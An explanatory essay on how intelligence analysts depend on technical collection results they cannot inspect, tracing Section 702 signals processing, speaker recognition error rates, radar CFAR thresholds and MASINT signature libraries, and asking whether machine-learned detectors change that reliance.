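# Intelligence analysts' reliance on technical collection processing they cannot inspect, and whether machine learning changes it

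## What analysts receive and what they cannot see

All-source intelligence analysts combine reporting from every kind of collection, such as intercepted phone calls and satellite photographs, into judgments for decision-makers. Much of that reporting is heavily processed before it reaches them. Sensors, software and specialists have turned a faint radio signal, or a few particles on a filter, into a sentence, and the analyst works from that sentence. Analysts have relied for decades on technical results they could not inspect, and intelligence agencies have developed tests, records and rules meant to make that reliance defensible. Machine learning has raised the issue again because engineers can now build a detector whose decision rule nobody wrote or can readily explain.

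A public example from 2006 shows the form such a result can take. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released its two-sentence *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006) on October 16, a week after North Korea announced a nuclear test. ODNI reported that air samples from October 11 contained radioactive debris, that the debris "confirms" an underground nuclear explosion near P'unggye on October 9, and that the yield was less than a kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

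An analyst writing about North Korea's arsenal would learn from this text what happened, where and when, and an upper limit on its size. She would see the word "confirms" but none of the reasoning behind it. She would not learn which isotopes the laboratory found or in what quantity, where the samples came from, whether the yield figure is based on the air samples or on seismometer readings, or how large its error might be. An analyst with the right clearances would presumably have received something longer.

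Some of the missing detail affects whether the conclusion holds. The Federation of American Scientists explained in *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear* that a real leak from the test cavity would carry many telltale particles, some of them informative about the bomb's design. A slow seep through cracks in the granite might release little more than gases such as xenon-133. Plants that reprocess nuclear fuel can also release xenon-133, so that gas alone points to a test only after somebody has ruled out such a plant as the source. A reader told only of "radioactive debris" cannot tell which kind of sample it was. A doubter could not go back later and measure again, because xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days and roughly one sixty-fourth of it is left after a month.

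Outsiders could still compare ODNI's conclusion with the public information on the test. Garwin and von Hippel did this in *A Technical Analysis* and found the two consistent. Such a comparison is a much weaker check than reviewing the laboratory's work, and few all-source analysts could have made even the comparison.

### From sensor to assessment

ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists six basic collection disciplines, two of which supply most of the results discussed here. Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted communications, radar and other electronic emissions, and "foreign instrumentation signals" such as the data a missile radios back during a test. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects, processes and reports it. Measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT) comes from measuring physical properties of objects and events. ODNI's primer *MASINT* (2022) divides it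 into six branches: geophysical, radar, radio frequency, electro-optical, materials and nuclear radiation. The North Korean air samples belong to the materials branch.

Each discipline searches differently. SIGINT systems often start from a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or email address that is used to pick communications out of a larger stream. MASINT specialists compare a new measurement with a signature library, a reference collection of previously measured or modelled characteristics. The primer defines a signature as a set of characteristics that together distinguish one object or event from another.

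The same radio energy yields different intelligence depending on who processes it. According to ODNI, SIGINT staff extract the content of communications from it, while MASINT staff extract the signature of a weapon system. *Intelligence Community of the 21st Century*, a 1996 study by staff of the House intelligence committee, records a similar argument that the disciplines differ more in the type of information people extract than in the physics of the collection system. An analyst who knows only that "a radio sensor detected a launcher" therefore knows rather little about what the finding depends on. The finding depends mostly on the processing chain, the sequence of sensors, software and people that turns a raw signal or measurement into a reported result.

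The chain for an air sample might begin when officials decide they need to know whether a nuclear test took place. A crew or a ground station draws air through collection equipment downwind. A laboratory measures the isotopes in the sample and compares them with what explosions, reactors and reprocessing plants give off. A technical specialist, who works on one collection discipline and can examine its data and methods, writes up the result. The all-source analyst, who becomes involved only at this point, compares the report with seismic records, imagery and intercepts and writes an assessment for policymakers. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides this work into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation, and describes processing as putting large amounts of data into a form that analysts can use.

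Making data usable means leaving some of it out, and writing the report leaves out more. NSA's *SIGINT style manual* (2010) tells reporters who are unsure of a number to round it and write "about," as in "about 300 killed." Its entry on credibility tells them to separate SIGINT facts from other information and to label comment as comment. These rules are sensible and make reports clear, but "about 300" could be off by five or by fifty, and the credibility entry does not tell reporters to explain how a fact was derived from the signal.

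### Why a method stays out of sight

Opacity here means that a user cannot access or does not understand the steps that affect whether an output is right. The cause may be that the method is secret, that the analyst lacks the expertise to follow it, or that nobody can explain it intelligibly. People who complain about "black boxes" tend not to distinguish these causes, which have quite different remedies.

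Agencies keep their detection methods secret because a target who learns how he was detected can change his behaviour. NSA tells its reporters to use compartment markings, which restrict sensitive material to people cleared for it. An analyst with a top-level clearance may still not be cleared for a given compartment. In that case a good explanation exists, but the analyst needs access, or a colleague who has access, to see it.

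Missing expertise is harder to fix by decree. The House staff study concluded that MASINT was "not well understood" by the intelligence community as a whole. US forces could already identify hostile fighter aircraft from MASINT signature data, but few people knew that the analysis came from MASINT resources. The study also held that specialists needed scientific training that agencies did not typically provide, and that the expertise of scientists who spent a whole career in government would become outdated.

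The best figures on this are from 1997, when evaluators for the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Measurement and Signature Intelligence* visited 65 organisations, about 30 of them at the warfighting level. At that level, roughly 49 percent of collection managers, MASINT representatives and mission planners lacked a good understanding of the discipline. Among respondents with MASINT responsibilities, 51 percent reported no formal training in it. Representatives of two of the seven unified commands visited did not know what a MASINT product was. The standard was also low. An organisation passed if one person in it could tell MASINT from the other disciplines and judge when to request it, and nobody had to interpret a spectrum. The respondents were military staff and planners, so the figures do not transfer directly to all-source analysts in Washington. However, a quarter of a century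 later, the subtitle of ODNI's primer on MASINT still described it as a "misunderstood intelligence discipline".

Analysts also rely on methods that no one can explain. Philosophers' standard example is computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) observed that most simulations involve computations so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. In intelligence work, the likely example is a learned detector, whose decision rule comes from fitting a model to example data rather than being written by an engineer. Its builders may be able to read every number in the model and still be unable to explain why it scored one sonar trace as a submarine and not another. Neither a security clearance nor a physics degree would help them explain it. Older systems may also have parts that no one can explain,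 such as a threshold that someone tuned by trial and error years ago and that everyone has left alone because it works.

Humphreys also supplied the definition that most later writers start from. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if that agent "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is therefore opaque to X if X lacks knowledge of even one relevant element. He adds that which elements count as relevant depends on the kind of process.

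The definition covers every case above because it is relative to a person and a time. The secret method is opaque to an analyst who has no access to it on Monday. If an official briefs her on Tuesday and she can follow the briefing, it is no longer opaque to her, although the process has not changed. Opacity also varies between people at the same time, so a laboratory file can be opaque to a political analyst but not to a radiochemist. A method without an intelligible account is opaque to everyone, at least for now. A method can also become opaque, as when the only engineer who understood a program retires and nobody left in the office that runs it understands it.

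In Humphreys's stronger sense, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. A method that nobody can explain today does not necessarily qualify, since the explanation may be missing merely because no one has funded the study. Calling a method essentially opaque requires an argument about what human beings could ever know.

Taken literally, the basic definition makes nearly every technical report opaque to nearly every all-source analyst, including reports that deserve complete trust, because one missing element is enough. The philosopher Claus Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Alvarado (2021) objects in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulation and machine learning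 does not stem from the person's limitations. Neither amendment shows that an opaque result is a bad one. Humphreys lists it as a long-standing question whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display represents something real.

### What the directives ask for

American analysts do not have to answer that question each time they write, but they must meet ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, which applies to every US intelligence agency. Its nine "tradecraft standards" require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methodologies; express and explain uncertainty; separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments; analyse alternatives; show relevance to the customer; argue clearly and logically; explain how their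 judgments have changed or stayed the same; judge accurately; and use visual material where it is effective.

The standard on quality and credibility is the one that addresses technical collection. Under it, analysts should identify the sources and methodologies behind a judgment and describe the factors that affect how credible a source is. ODNI's examples include accuracy and completeness, possible denial and deception by the target, the age of the information, and "technical elements of collection". The list also includes access, motivation and bias, which apply more to human informants than to instruments such as seismometers. A description "can include" these factors, so the technical elements are optional. ODNI does not define those elements, so a description could give anything from the words "satellite sensor" to a full error budget.

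The standard on uncertainty requires analysts who express likelihood to use fixed terms, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. The scale applies to the analyst's judgment about the world, not to the laboratory report she started from. She cannot convert a word like "confirms" in that report into a percentage unless someone tells her how often such a finding turns out wrong.

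ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, governs how analysts pass on what they do know about their sources. They must attach a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly or an aspect of the analysis depends on one. The endnote includes the originator, an identifier that lets a reader retrieve the source, dates, and classification. A "source descriptor", in the text or in the note, briefly describes the factors that affect the source's quality or credibility. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement covering the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base, which sources matter most, and where sources corroborate or conflict with each other.

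Two provisions determine how far down the processing chain this trail goes. An endnote should point to the most original source that presents the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis", which for a technical finding will normally be the specialist's report, not the underlying spectrum or recording. For intelligence sources, analysts must also derive the descriptor from the source document. They must flag and explain any substantial change, and may write their own descriptor only for some publicly available material. The all-source analyst is therefore mostly relaying the collecting agency's description. If that agency left out the false-alarm rate (the share of target-free cases in which the detector reports a target), the rules don't provide a substitute. Secrecy can remove further detail, since authors may omit elements of an endnote that would raise its classification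 above that of the main text.

Describing a method's credibility is separate from explaining its internals, which neither directive requires. For example, two notes might accompany the air-sample finding. One describes the detector's electronics, the software that fits peaks to the spectrum, and the equations. The other records that the laboratory has run the procedure on several hundred samples of known origin, that it wrongly reported a test in two of them, and that releases from reprocessing plants are the usual cause of error. (The figures are invented.) A reader with only the first note could not say how much to believe the finding. The second would let her write a decent source descriptor without understanding the physics. It rests on calibration, which means relating an instrument's output to known reference cases so that its errors can be stated.

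A description of credibility still has to suit its reader. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) give the example of a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will hesitate, so the same output can lead to a reliable judgment or an unreliable one, depending on the user. They argue that most users cannot assess such a system and depend chiefly on certification by people who can. The counterpart in intelligence agencies is assurance, which consists of the tests, records, rules and responsible people that give a user grounds to rely on an output without inspecting how it was made.

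The directives presuppose assurance somewhere upstream but do little to create it. If it was reasonable to rely on unexplained technical results, something in the older processing chains must have made it so. The first question is what that was, and the second is whether the answer changes when the detector uses machine learning. Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 mentions machine learning, though artificial intelligence has its own directive, ICD 505, in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

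## How a selector becomes a signals intelligence report

The best public record of an older processing chain concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the US government compels American communications companies to hand over the calls and messages of foreigners outside the country. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, wrote the newest detailed account, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), on which a full board has not voted. It reports that the programme contributed to 24 percent of NSA's intelligence reports in 2025 and supplied information for 63 percent of the articles in that year's President's Daily Brief. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection continues under a one-year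 certification that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved in March.

Suppose CIA officers find a mobile number in a shipping company's papers and think it belongs to a man who buys components for a foreign missile programme. Months later, an all-source analyst reads one sentence about what the buyer said on the phone. The buyer and the probabilities given for him below are invented.

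### Choosing the number

The CIA nominates the number, and NSA decides whether to "task" it, or order collection on it. The board's staff define selectors as communications facilities "assessed to be used by the target", so someone must judge that the buyer uses the number before NSA collects anything. Both agencies must assess that every known user of the number is a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad. An analyst must also have reason to expect that the buyer will possess, receive or communicate intelligence in one of four approved categories: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. The staff put the total at about 350,000 targets a year.

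This stage reduces a lead with some context to a string of digits on a list. The reasons for thinking the digits belong to the buyer stay in a tasking record, which overseers can inspect.

ODNI's *29th joint assessment of section 702 compliance* (2025) sorts NSA's tasking errors from June to November 2022 by cause. In the largest group, NSA had a weak basis for expecting intelligence from the target, and in the next largest, a weak basis for believing that the target was abroad. Others came from mistyped identifiers, or from administrative updates that put a selector back on collection without the full checks. Most of the period's tasking errors occurred because one office had misunderstood one aspect of the rules. Errors like these cluster, so an average error rate is a poor guide to the rate in any particular batch of selectors.

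If the buyer throws away his SIM card, the phone company may also reissue his number to a student, and NSA will collect the student's calls until somebody notices. The late removals that ODNI recorded mostly involved targets who had travelled to the United States, or accounts that someone seemed to have opened from there. There are fewer signs of a change when a number passes from one foreigner to another in the same city.

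The board's staff put NSA's targeting compliance at 99.82 percent or better between June 2021 and November 2024. The underlying error rate is the number of procedural incidents, including late notices and faulty paperwork, divided by the average number of selectors under collection. It does not measure how often a selector belongs to the intended person, because a reasonable mistake by an analyst who followed every rule does not count as an incident. The figure also covers nothing after November 2024, and the privacy group EPIC has since sued ODNI for an unpublished surveillance court opinion that, in EPIC's description, sets out "major compliance problems".

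### Matching, decoding and storage

Once NSA has tasked the number, a filter compares it with the identifiers attached to passing communications. The filter keeps a call if the digits match and drops it otherwise. Anyone can check this rule by hand and predict what it will do with the next call.

An analyst still needs to know which fields the filter examines. The government used to also acquire messages that merely referred to a target's selector, a practice known as "abouts" collection, so a hit on the buyer's number could have come from an email between two strangers who mentioned it. The government stopped the practice in 2017 and Congress prohibited it in 2024, so a hit now means that the communication was to or from the selector. Systems can still malfunction and acquire data about selectors that nobody tasked, which the reviewers call overcollection. The filter also can't catch a number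 mistyped at the previous stage, because it matches whatever number it is given.

A call that NSA picks up by radio needs much more work before anyone can search or hear it than one it obtains from a company. A declassified history of American signals satellites, reposted on the website Station HYPO, describes how noise may obscure the signal and other signals may share its frequency. Analysts compared the result to a stack of transparencies whose layers they had to separate before they could read any of them. Some signals were also encrypted. Machines could help only after people had listened to a signal, measured it, worked out its structure, and built what they learned into equipment or software. Decoding therefore depended on rules that engineers wrote, based on somebody's understanding of how a particular signal worked.

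Decoding produces sound or text, along with data such as the time and the numbers at each end. It removes the noise and any part of the signal that the software could not interpret. Poor separation may drop a few seconds of speech or merge two conversations. The time stamp can also be wrong, for instance if one system records local time and the next reads it as Greenwich time. The buyer's call at 11:30 on Tuesday night then becomes a Wednesday call, and an analyst who compares it with Tuesday's imagery will draw the wrong conclusion. Misdated and mistranslated intercepts were among the problems in the Gulf of Tonkin affair of 1964.

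NSA stores the material, and authorised staff search it with terms such as a name or number. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis, and be designed to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using large language models in this work erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Her concern is privacy. The rules do little for accuracy, though a mistyped search term does count as a violation because it is unlikely to retrieve foreign intelligence. An analyst who searches under one spelling of the buyer's name and misses a call filed under another breaks no rule, so compliance figures will not include the missed call. Material that no search retrieves stays unread, and NSA may keep it only for a limited time.

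### From speech to English text

A linguist now has to turn the buyer's call into English. An agency with more recordings than linguists can have software prepare a first transcript or translation, and such software has depended on statistics for decades. The classic speech recogniser chooses the sequence of words that makes this product as large as possible:

P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term measures how well the recording fits a candidate sentence, and the second measures how common the sentence is in the language. Early statistical translation programs used the same formula, with a foreign sentence in place of the sound. Engineers estimated both terms from large collections of examples instead of writing a rule for each word. Components fitted to data are therefore much older than today's neural networks, and a processing chain that contains such a component is partly opaque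 even when its selector match is clear.

The second term causes predictable errors because it pulls unclear sounds towards common words, while the words an analyst cares about most are often rare, such as a surname, a part number or a code name. The resulting sentence may read naturally, so a reader who sees only the text has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Human translators also face ambiguity. Suppose the buyer uses a phrase that could mean that the parts have arrived or that they are about to. The translator has to choose one meaning, and the English sentence doesn't show the other. A second linguist can catch a wrong choice only by going back to the recording.

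### From the device to the person

A match in the filter shows that a call involved a certain number. The analyst wants to know what the buyer said, so the number must still be his and he must have been the person speaking. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the number is still his, and that he makes 80 percent of the calls on it because he also lends the handset to his brother and his driver. The probability that he made a given call is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent, ignoring the small chance that he used the phone after the number passed to someone else. On the scale in ICD 203, that is "likely". This uncertainty remains even if the match is free of error, and reading the filter's code would not reduce it.

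Other evidence can strengthen the identification. The speaker may give his name, mention a trip the buyer is known to have taken, or sound like the buyer. Speaker recognition software automates the voice comparison. It converts each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, calculates how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more true matches. Researchers often summarise performance by the equal error rate, which *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines as the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate.

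Outsiders can judge this technology because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has for decades run public speaker recognition evaluations, in which teams test their systems on the same data under the same rules. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025) describes the latest round, which included noisy telephone conversations, various compression formats and audio from video. The telephone speech is sampled at 8 kHz, which removes all sound above 4 kHz, including some of what distinguishes one voice from another. In one track, teams could train only on the organisers' data, which was mostly telephone speech, although the test also included audio from video. An intelligence agency has a similar problem whenever it applies a system to a language or channel that was scarce in the training data.

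Error rates on this test remain substantial. In *Xi+* (2025), an older type of model had an equal error rate of 18.4 percent on the 2024 evaluation set, and the best variant reached 11.7 percent. These are one team's models, not the overall results of the evaluation, and NSA's own systems may do better or worse. At an equal error rate of 11.7 percent, the software reports a match for 88.3 percent of same-speaker pairs and 11.7 percent of different-speaker pairs. A reported match is therefore about 7.5 times as probable if the speaker is the buyer as if the speaker is somebody else, so by Bayes' theorem the analyst should multiply her prior odds by about 7.5.

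| Situation | Chance beforehand that the buyer is speaking | After a reported match | After a reported non-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call on the number linked to the buyer | 76% | 96% | 30% |
| A call from a large pool in which he makes 1 call in 100 | 1% | 7% | 0.1% |

With the same software and the same threshold, the identification is "almost certain" in the first situation, but more than nine in ten matches are wrong in the second. An operator searching a large pool would choose a stricter threshold and accept more misses. A reader who learns only that "voice comparison identified the speaker" cannot tell which situation produced the match. She needs the error rate on comparable recordings and some idea of how NSA came to compare this call with the buyer's voice.

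She also needs to know where the reference recording came from. If NSA took its sample of the buyer's voice from earlier calls on the same number, a match shows only that the same person is still using the phone, not that this person is the buyer. If the buyer's brother had been using the number all along, the software could match his voice correctly every time and she could still mistake him for the buyer.

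### What the report retains

NSA shares its findings with other agencies mainly through formal written products called serialized reports. *Review of U.S. Person Privacy Protections in the Production and Dissemination* (Richards, 2017) describes how staff prepare them. Staff write a report only when the information meets a stated intelligence requirement. A senior analyst must review any draft that contains information about Americans before NSA releases it. Staff usually replace an American's identity with a phrase such as "a named U.S. company", and no more than 20 officials can approve a reader's request for the name. The report also includes instructions on who may see the information and how they may use it.

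The sentence that reaches the all-source analyst might be: "In early March, a missile procurement official told an associate that a shipment of valves would arrive on Thursday, from a named U.S. company." She sees the speaker's role, the content, an approximate date and the handling instructions around the text. She would not ordinarily see the voice score or the shipping papers that first linked the number to the buyer, or learn that the brother borrows the phone or that the verb has a second meaning. A careful reporter might add a labelled comment that the identification is tentative, but the published rules are far more specific about whether a reader may use a fact than about how strong the identification behind it is. Richards was reviewing privacy, so her account is weak evidence of how NSA handles accuracy internally.

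A single NSA report may combine information obtained under several legal authorities. ODNI's reviewers noted that, for a report with several sources, NSA's own records do not let it readily determine which source a reference to an American came from. Anyone who later discovered that one source was wrong would have to reconstruct what depended on it. When analysts were late to stop collection on a selector that an American was using, NSA recalled any reporting that drew on the improper collection. That remedy begins with the discovery of a legal violation, so it would not catch a lawful intercept attributed to the wrong foreigner.

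Missing detail about the selector also makes it hard to count sources. Three reports about the buyer, issued over three months, look like three pieces of evidence. If all three come from the same number, they share the assumption that the buyer was holding the phone, and all three are wrong if the brother was holding it. The analyst can judge whether the reports corroborate each other only if NSA tells her whether the calls came from one phone.

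## How signature libraries and detection thresholds identify an object

Specialists who compare a new measurement with a signature library must decide how close a match has to be. A phone number either equals a selector on NSA's list or does not, but physical measurements never repeat that exactly. A radar drifts in frequency as it warms up, and a truck sounds different on gravel.

A sensor has to detect an object before the object's signature can be compared with those in a library. Detection means deciding whether a measurement contains anything besides background, and identification means deciding what that thing is. A sensor can be good at detection and poor at identification. Lum reported in *The measure of MASINT* (1998) that hyperspectral sensors, which record light in hundreds of narrow colour bands, could detect a tank under camouflage netting because its spectrum differed from that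 of the surrounding trees. An official at the Pentagon's Central MASINT Office told Lum that identifying such objects within seconds was at least five years away, because the office was still assembling the signature collections.

A report that a sensor "detected a launcher" combines the two decisions. The sensor may have found a large metal object beyond reasonable doubt, while the word "launcher" depends on a mediocre match with one library entry.

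### Setting a threshold

A radar divides the area it searches into cells and measures the power it receives from each. It measures some power even in empty cells, because of noise in the receiver and clutter (unwanted echoes from waves, rain or terrain). The detector reports a target in any cell whose power exceeds a threshold. As in speaker recognition, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

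Engineers usually choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first and work out the threshold from it. For this they need a formula for how background power varies. The radars of the 1960s had coarse resolution, and their sea clutter fitted the exponential distribution well, as Weinberg recounts in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017). If the average background power is m, the share of empty cells with power above a threshold T is then

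P(false alarm) = e^(−T/m)

For one false alarm per million cells, the threshold T must be m × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 times the average, m.

The designer also has to know m. Levanon, in *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR)*, works through a case in which the noise has twice the amplitude that the designer assumed, and therefore four times the power. The false-alarm rate rises from one in 100,000 to 5.6 percent. Since weather alone can change the background that much, detectors estimate it as they go. For each cell, the detector skips the cells immediately alongside, in case a large target spills into them. It then averages the power in a set of reference cells a little further out and multiplies the average by a fixed factor to get a local threshold. Engineers call this constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection because, under the exponential model, the rate no longer depends on the strength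 of the background. With N reference cells and a threshold of τ times their summed power, the formula is

P(false alarm) = (1 + τ)^(−N)

For 32 reference cells and a false-alarm rate of one per million, τ is 0.54, which puts the threshold at 17.3 times the average of the reference cells. The factor is higher than 13.8 because the average of 32 cells is an estimate of m. The higher threshold makes the detector miss a few more weak targets.

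CFAR detection assumes that the reference cells resemble the cell under test. If a second ship lies among them, its echo raises the average and can hide the first ship. Rohling's *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* proposed ranking the reference cells by power and using one of the ranked values instead of the average, so that a single strong echo matters less. In Weinberg's simulations, strong interference seriously degraded the averaging detector but did less harm to Rohling's. When Weinberg simulated a patch of stronger clutter spreading across the reference cells, the false-alarm rate first fell below the design rate, then jumped above it when the patch reached the cell under test. On a real radar, this would tend to produce false alarms along coastlines and the edges of rainstorms.

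A good estimate of the average does not help if the formula itself is wrong. Suppose the clutter is spiky, with mostly weak echoes and a few very strong ones, and follows a Weibull distribution with shape 0.5 and the same average m. (A shape of 1 would give the exponential distribution back.) The share of empty cells above the threshold is now

P(false alarm) = e^(−√(2T/m))

At 13.8 times the average, this comes to 0.0052, or about 5,200 false alarms per million cells instead of one. If a million cells contained five ships, an operator would have to find them among some 5,200 false reports. To restore the intended rate, engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 95 times the average. For a ship whose echo fluctuates exponentially around 100 times the average background, the higher threshold would cut the chance of detection in a single look from about 87 percent to 39 percent.

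A shape parameter of 0.5 produces deliberately spiky clutter, but real radars have the same problem. Lecture notes from the Università di Roma "La Sapienza" list the Weibull among the most popular models of observed clutter, and explain that detectors designed for Gaussian noise, which has exponentially distributed power, pass clutter spikes as targets far more often than their designers intended. Weinberg writes that, at sea, improvements in radar resolution changed the clutter statistics so much that older CFAR detectors no longer held their false-alarm rate, or held it only by missing too many targets.

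Engineers have since derived thresholds for other distributions, and recent designs such as *CT-CFAR* (2025) still assume one. Another approach is to rank pixels by brightness, so that in theory the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the background's distribution. *Wilcoxon Nonparametric CFAR Scheme for Ship Detection in SAR Image* (2024) tests such a detector on radar images. The detector needed a design rate of one in 100 million to achieve an actual rate of one in 10,000, because it also responded to speckle, the grainy variation in brightness in radar images. A ranking test still assumes that the pixels are independent samples of one background, whatever its distribution.

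A classical detector's stated false-alarm rate therefore holds only under its noise model. Reading the code would not reveal the error in the Weibull example, since the code does exactly what its designers intended. Engineers understood every step of these older detectors, but somebody still had to run them on real backgrounds and count the false alarms. An excess of 5,200 per million would soon be obvious, but confirming a very low rate takes a lot of data. Testers who see no false alarms in three million independent empty cells can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one per million, but only for the kind of sea, weather and radar settings they tested.

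### Building and updating a library

Specialists make some library entries by measurement, for instance by recording a known vehicle on a test range or by obtaining a foreign radar and measuring its pulses. They make others by modelling, for instance by calculating the echo that an aircraft of a certain shape should return. For radars, GlobalSpec's *ELINT*, an extract from a textbook on radar interception, distinguishes "observed" data, which come largely from intercepts, from "assessed" data, which are an analyst's best estimate from all available information, including engineering calculations.

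An entry may describe a signal that nobody has intercepted. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) required the service's intelligence centre to predict the "wartime reserve modes" of foreign systems on request and report the predictions through its database of emitters (equipment that gives off radio energy, usually radars). A military holds such modes back in peacetime so that its opponents cannot prepare for them, as Rohde & Schwarz's *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems* explains. Including predictions is sensible because the modes might not be intercepted until a war begins, but a match with a predicted entry depends on the prediction as well as the measurement.

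Every entry also needs a label that records what the object was and, ideally, its condition and the instrument that measured it. Official definitions differ on how much a signature can establish. The Department of Defense (2008) defined a signature as one or more characteristics that consistently recur and "uniquely identifies" a piece of equipment, activity, individual or event. The directive's 2013 replacement, *Management of Intelligence Mission Data (IMD) in DoD Acquisition*, omits "uniquely". ODNI's later primer makes a stronger claim, comparing signatures to DNA and describing characteristics that allow an object to be recognised "every time it is encountered". That is too strong for most military equipment, because people repaint, repair, modify and sell it.

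The 2008 directive put the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in charge of a national signatures programme, which continues as the Signature Support Program. It links separate data centres into a shared pool, with common tags and one point of entry at each level of classification. Each centre is responsible for the content and quality of the data it holds. Common tags help users find entries and read them by machine, but users can't tell from the tags whether an entry was labelled correctly. The 2013 directive also requires weapons programmes to work out how gaps in the data would affect their systems.

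The emitter database has the best public account of how entries change. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), staff or software compare new intercepts with the known limits for each emitter and flag those that fall outside. The centre that programs aircraft equipment can then ask whether the radar has really changed. NSA assesses the signal as observed, and the military services' intelligence centres assess it against all sources. This check is valuable because an odd reading may come from a faulty receiver. The programming centre can start work on an update before it gets an answer, because a pilot may need the update urgently.

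Urgent changes should reach the field within 72 hours, while routine ones generally come about every 18 months. Gathering the underlying intelligence can take much longer. For *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners how long it took to develop an update to an aircraft's file of known threats. The answers were less than a week at best and six months on average. The worst case in their table is that the necessary intelligence "is never found".

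### Comparing a measurement with an entry

The matched filter, a standard method for comparing spectra, gives most weight to the colour bands in which the target stands out from the background's normal variation. In the simplest version, each band's weight is the difference between the library spectrum and the average background, divided by the variance of the background in that band. The software multiplies each band's departure from the average background by its weight, adds up the results, and divides by the total that a pure sample of the target would produce. Average background then scores 0 and a pixel full of the target scores 1. A fuller version of the formula corrects for bands that tend to rise and fall together.

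For example, suppose there are two bands, and a military paint is 4 units brighter than vegetation in both. The brightness of vegetation has a standard deviation of 4 units in the first band and 1 unit in the second, so the variances are 16 and 1. The weights are 4/16 = 0.25 and 4/1 = 4, and pure paint gives a total of 0.25 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 17. The second band contributes 16 of the 17 because vegetation alone seldom varies by 4 units in that band.

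A vehicle that fills a quarter of a pixel scores 0.25. If variation in the two bands is independent and normally distributed, about 15 percent of plain vegetation pixels would score at least as high. Real sensors use many more bands and can separate target from background much better, but they still need a threshold. TU Berlin's *Detection Theory for Radar* derives one for a radar matched filter from a chosen false-alarm probability, as in the exponential example above.

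The filter measures how far a pixel departs from the background in the target's direction. Quite different materials can depart equally far, so a high score does not show that the pixel's spectrum matches the target's. For example, a material that is 4.25 units brighter than vegetation in the second band and no brighter in the first also scores exactly 1.

Radar emitters give specialists fewer numbers to compare. Vedula and colleagues describe the traditional method as a "memory game". The receiver summarises each signal by its average frequency, the rate at which pulses arrive, the length of each pulse and perhaps other features, and looks for a known radar with similar values. Early warning receivers recorded only a handful of features, while modern ones might record hundreds. One simple way to score the similarity is to take the difference in each feature, divide it by the normal spread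 for that entry, and combine the results:

distance = √[(frequency difference / spread)² + (interval difference / spread)² + (width difference / spread)²]

Dividing by the spread puts the features on a common scale. Otherwise a trivial difference of 2 megahertz would outweigh an important difference of a tenth of a microsecond. In the invented example below, the figures after the ± signs are the spreads.

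| | Frequency (MHz) | Interval between pulses (microseconds) | Pulse width (microseconds) | Distance from the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted signal | 9,412 | 1,005 | 0.9 | |
| Fishing boat's navigation radar | 9,410 ± 20 | 1,000 ± 10 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Coastal missile battery's search radar | 9,400 ± 10 | 1,010 ± 10 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.6 |

The software would report the fishing boat's radar as the best match. A specialist who looked at the calculation could see that pulse width accounts for most of the remaining mismatch, and that the missile battery's radar matches almost as well.

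### How a library can mislead

A program that always reports the nearest library entry will misidentify any source that has no entry. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the program reject any match beyond a maximum distance. With three independent, normally distributed features and a maximum distance of 3, the program would reject about 3 percent of genuine signals from a radar that is in the library. It would still accept a new radar that resembled one in the library. New signals are becoming easier to produce. *Electronic Warfare Vying for Control of the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2026), in the Journal of Electronic Defense, describes equipment that can now change its waveform through software, and Vedula and colleagues warn of radars that generate waveforms nobody has seen before.

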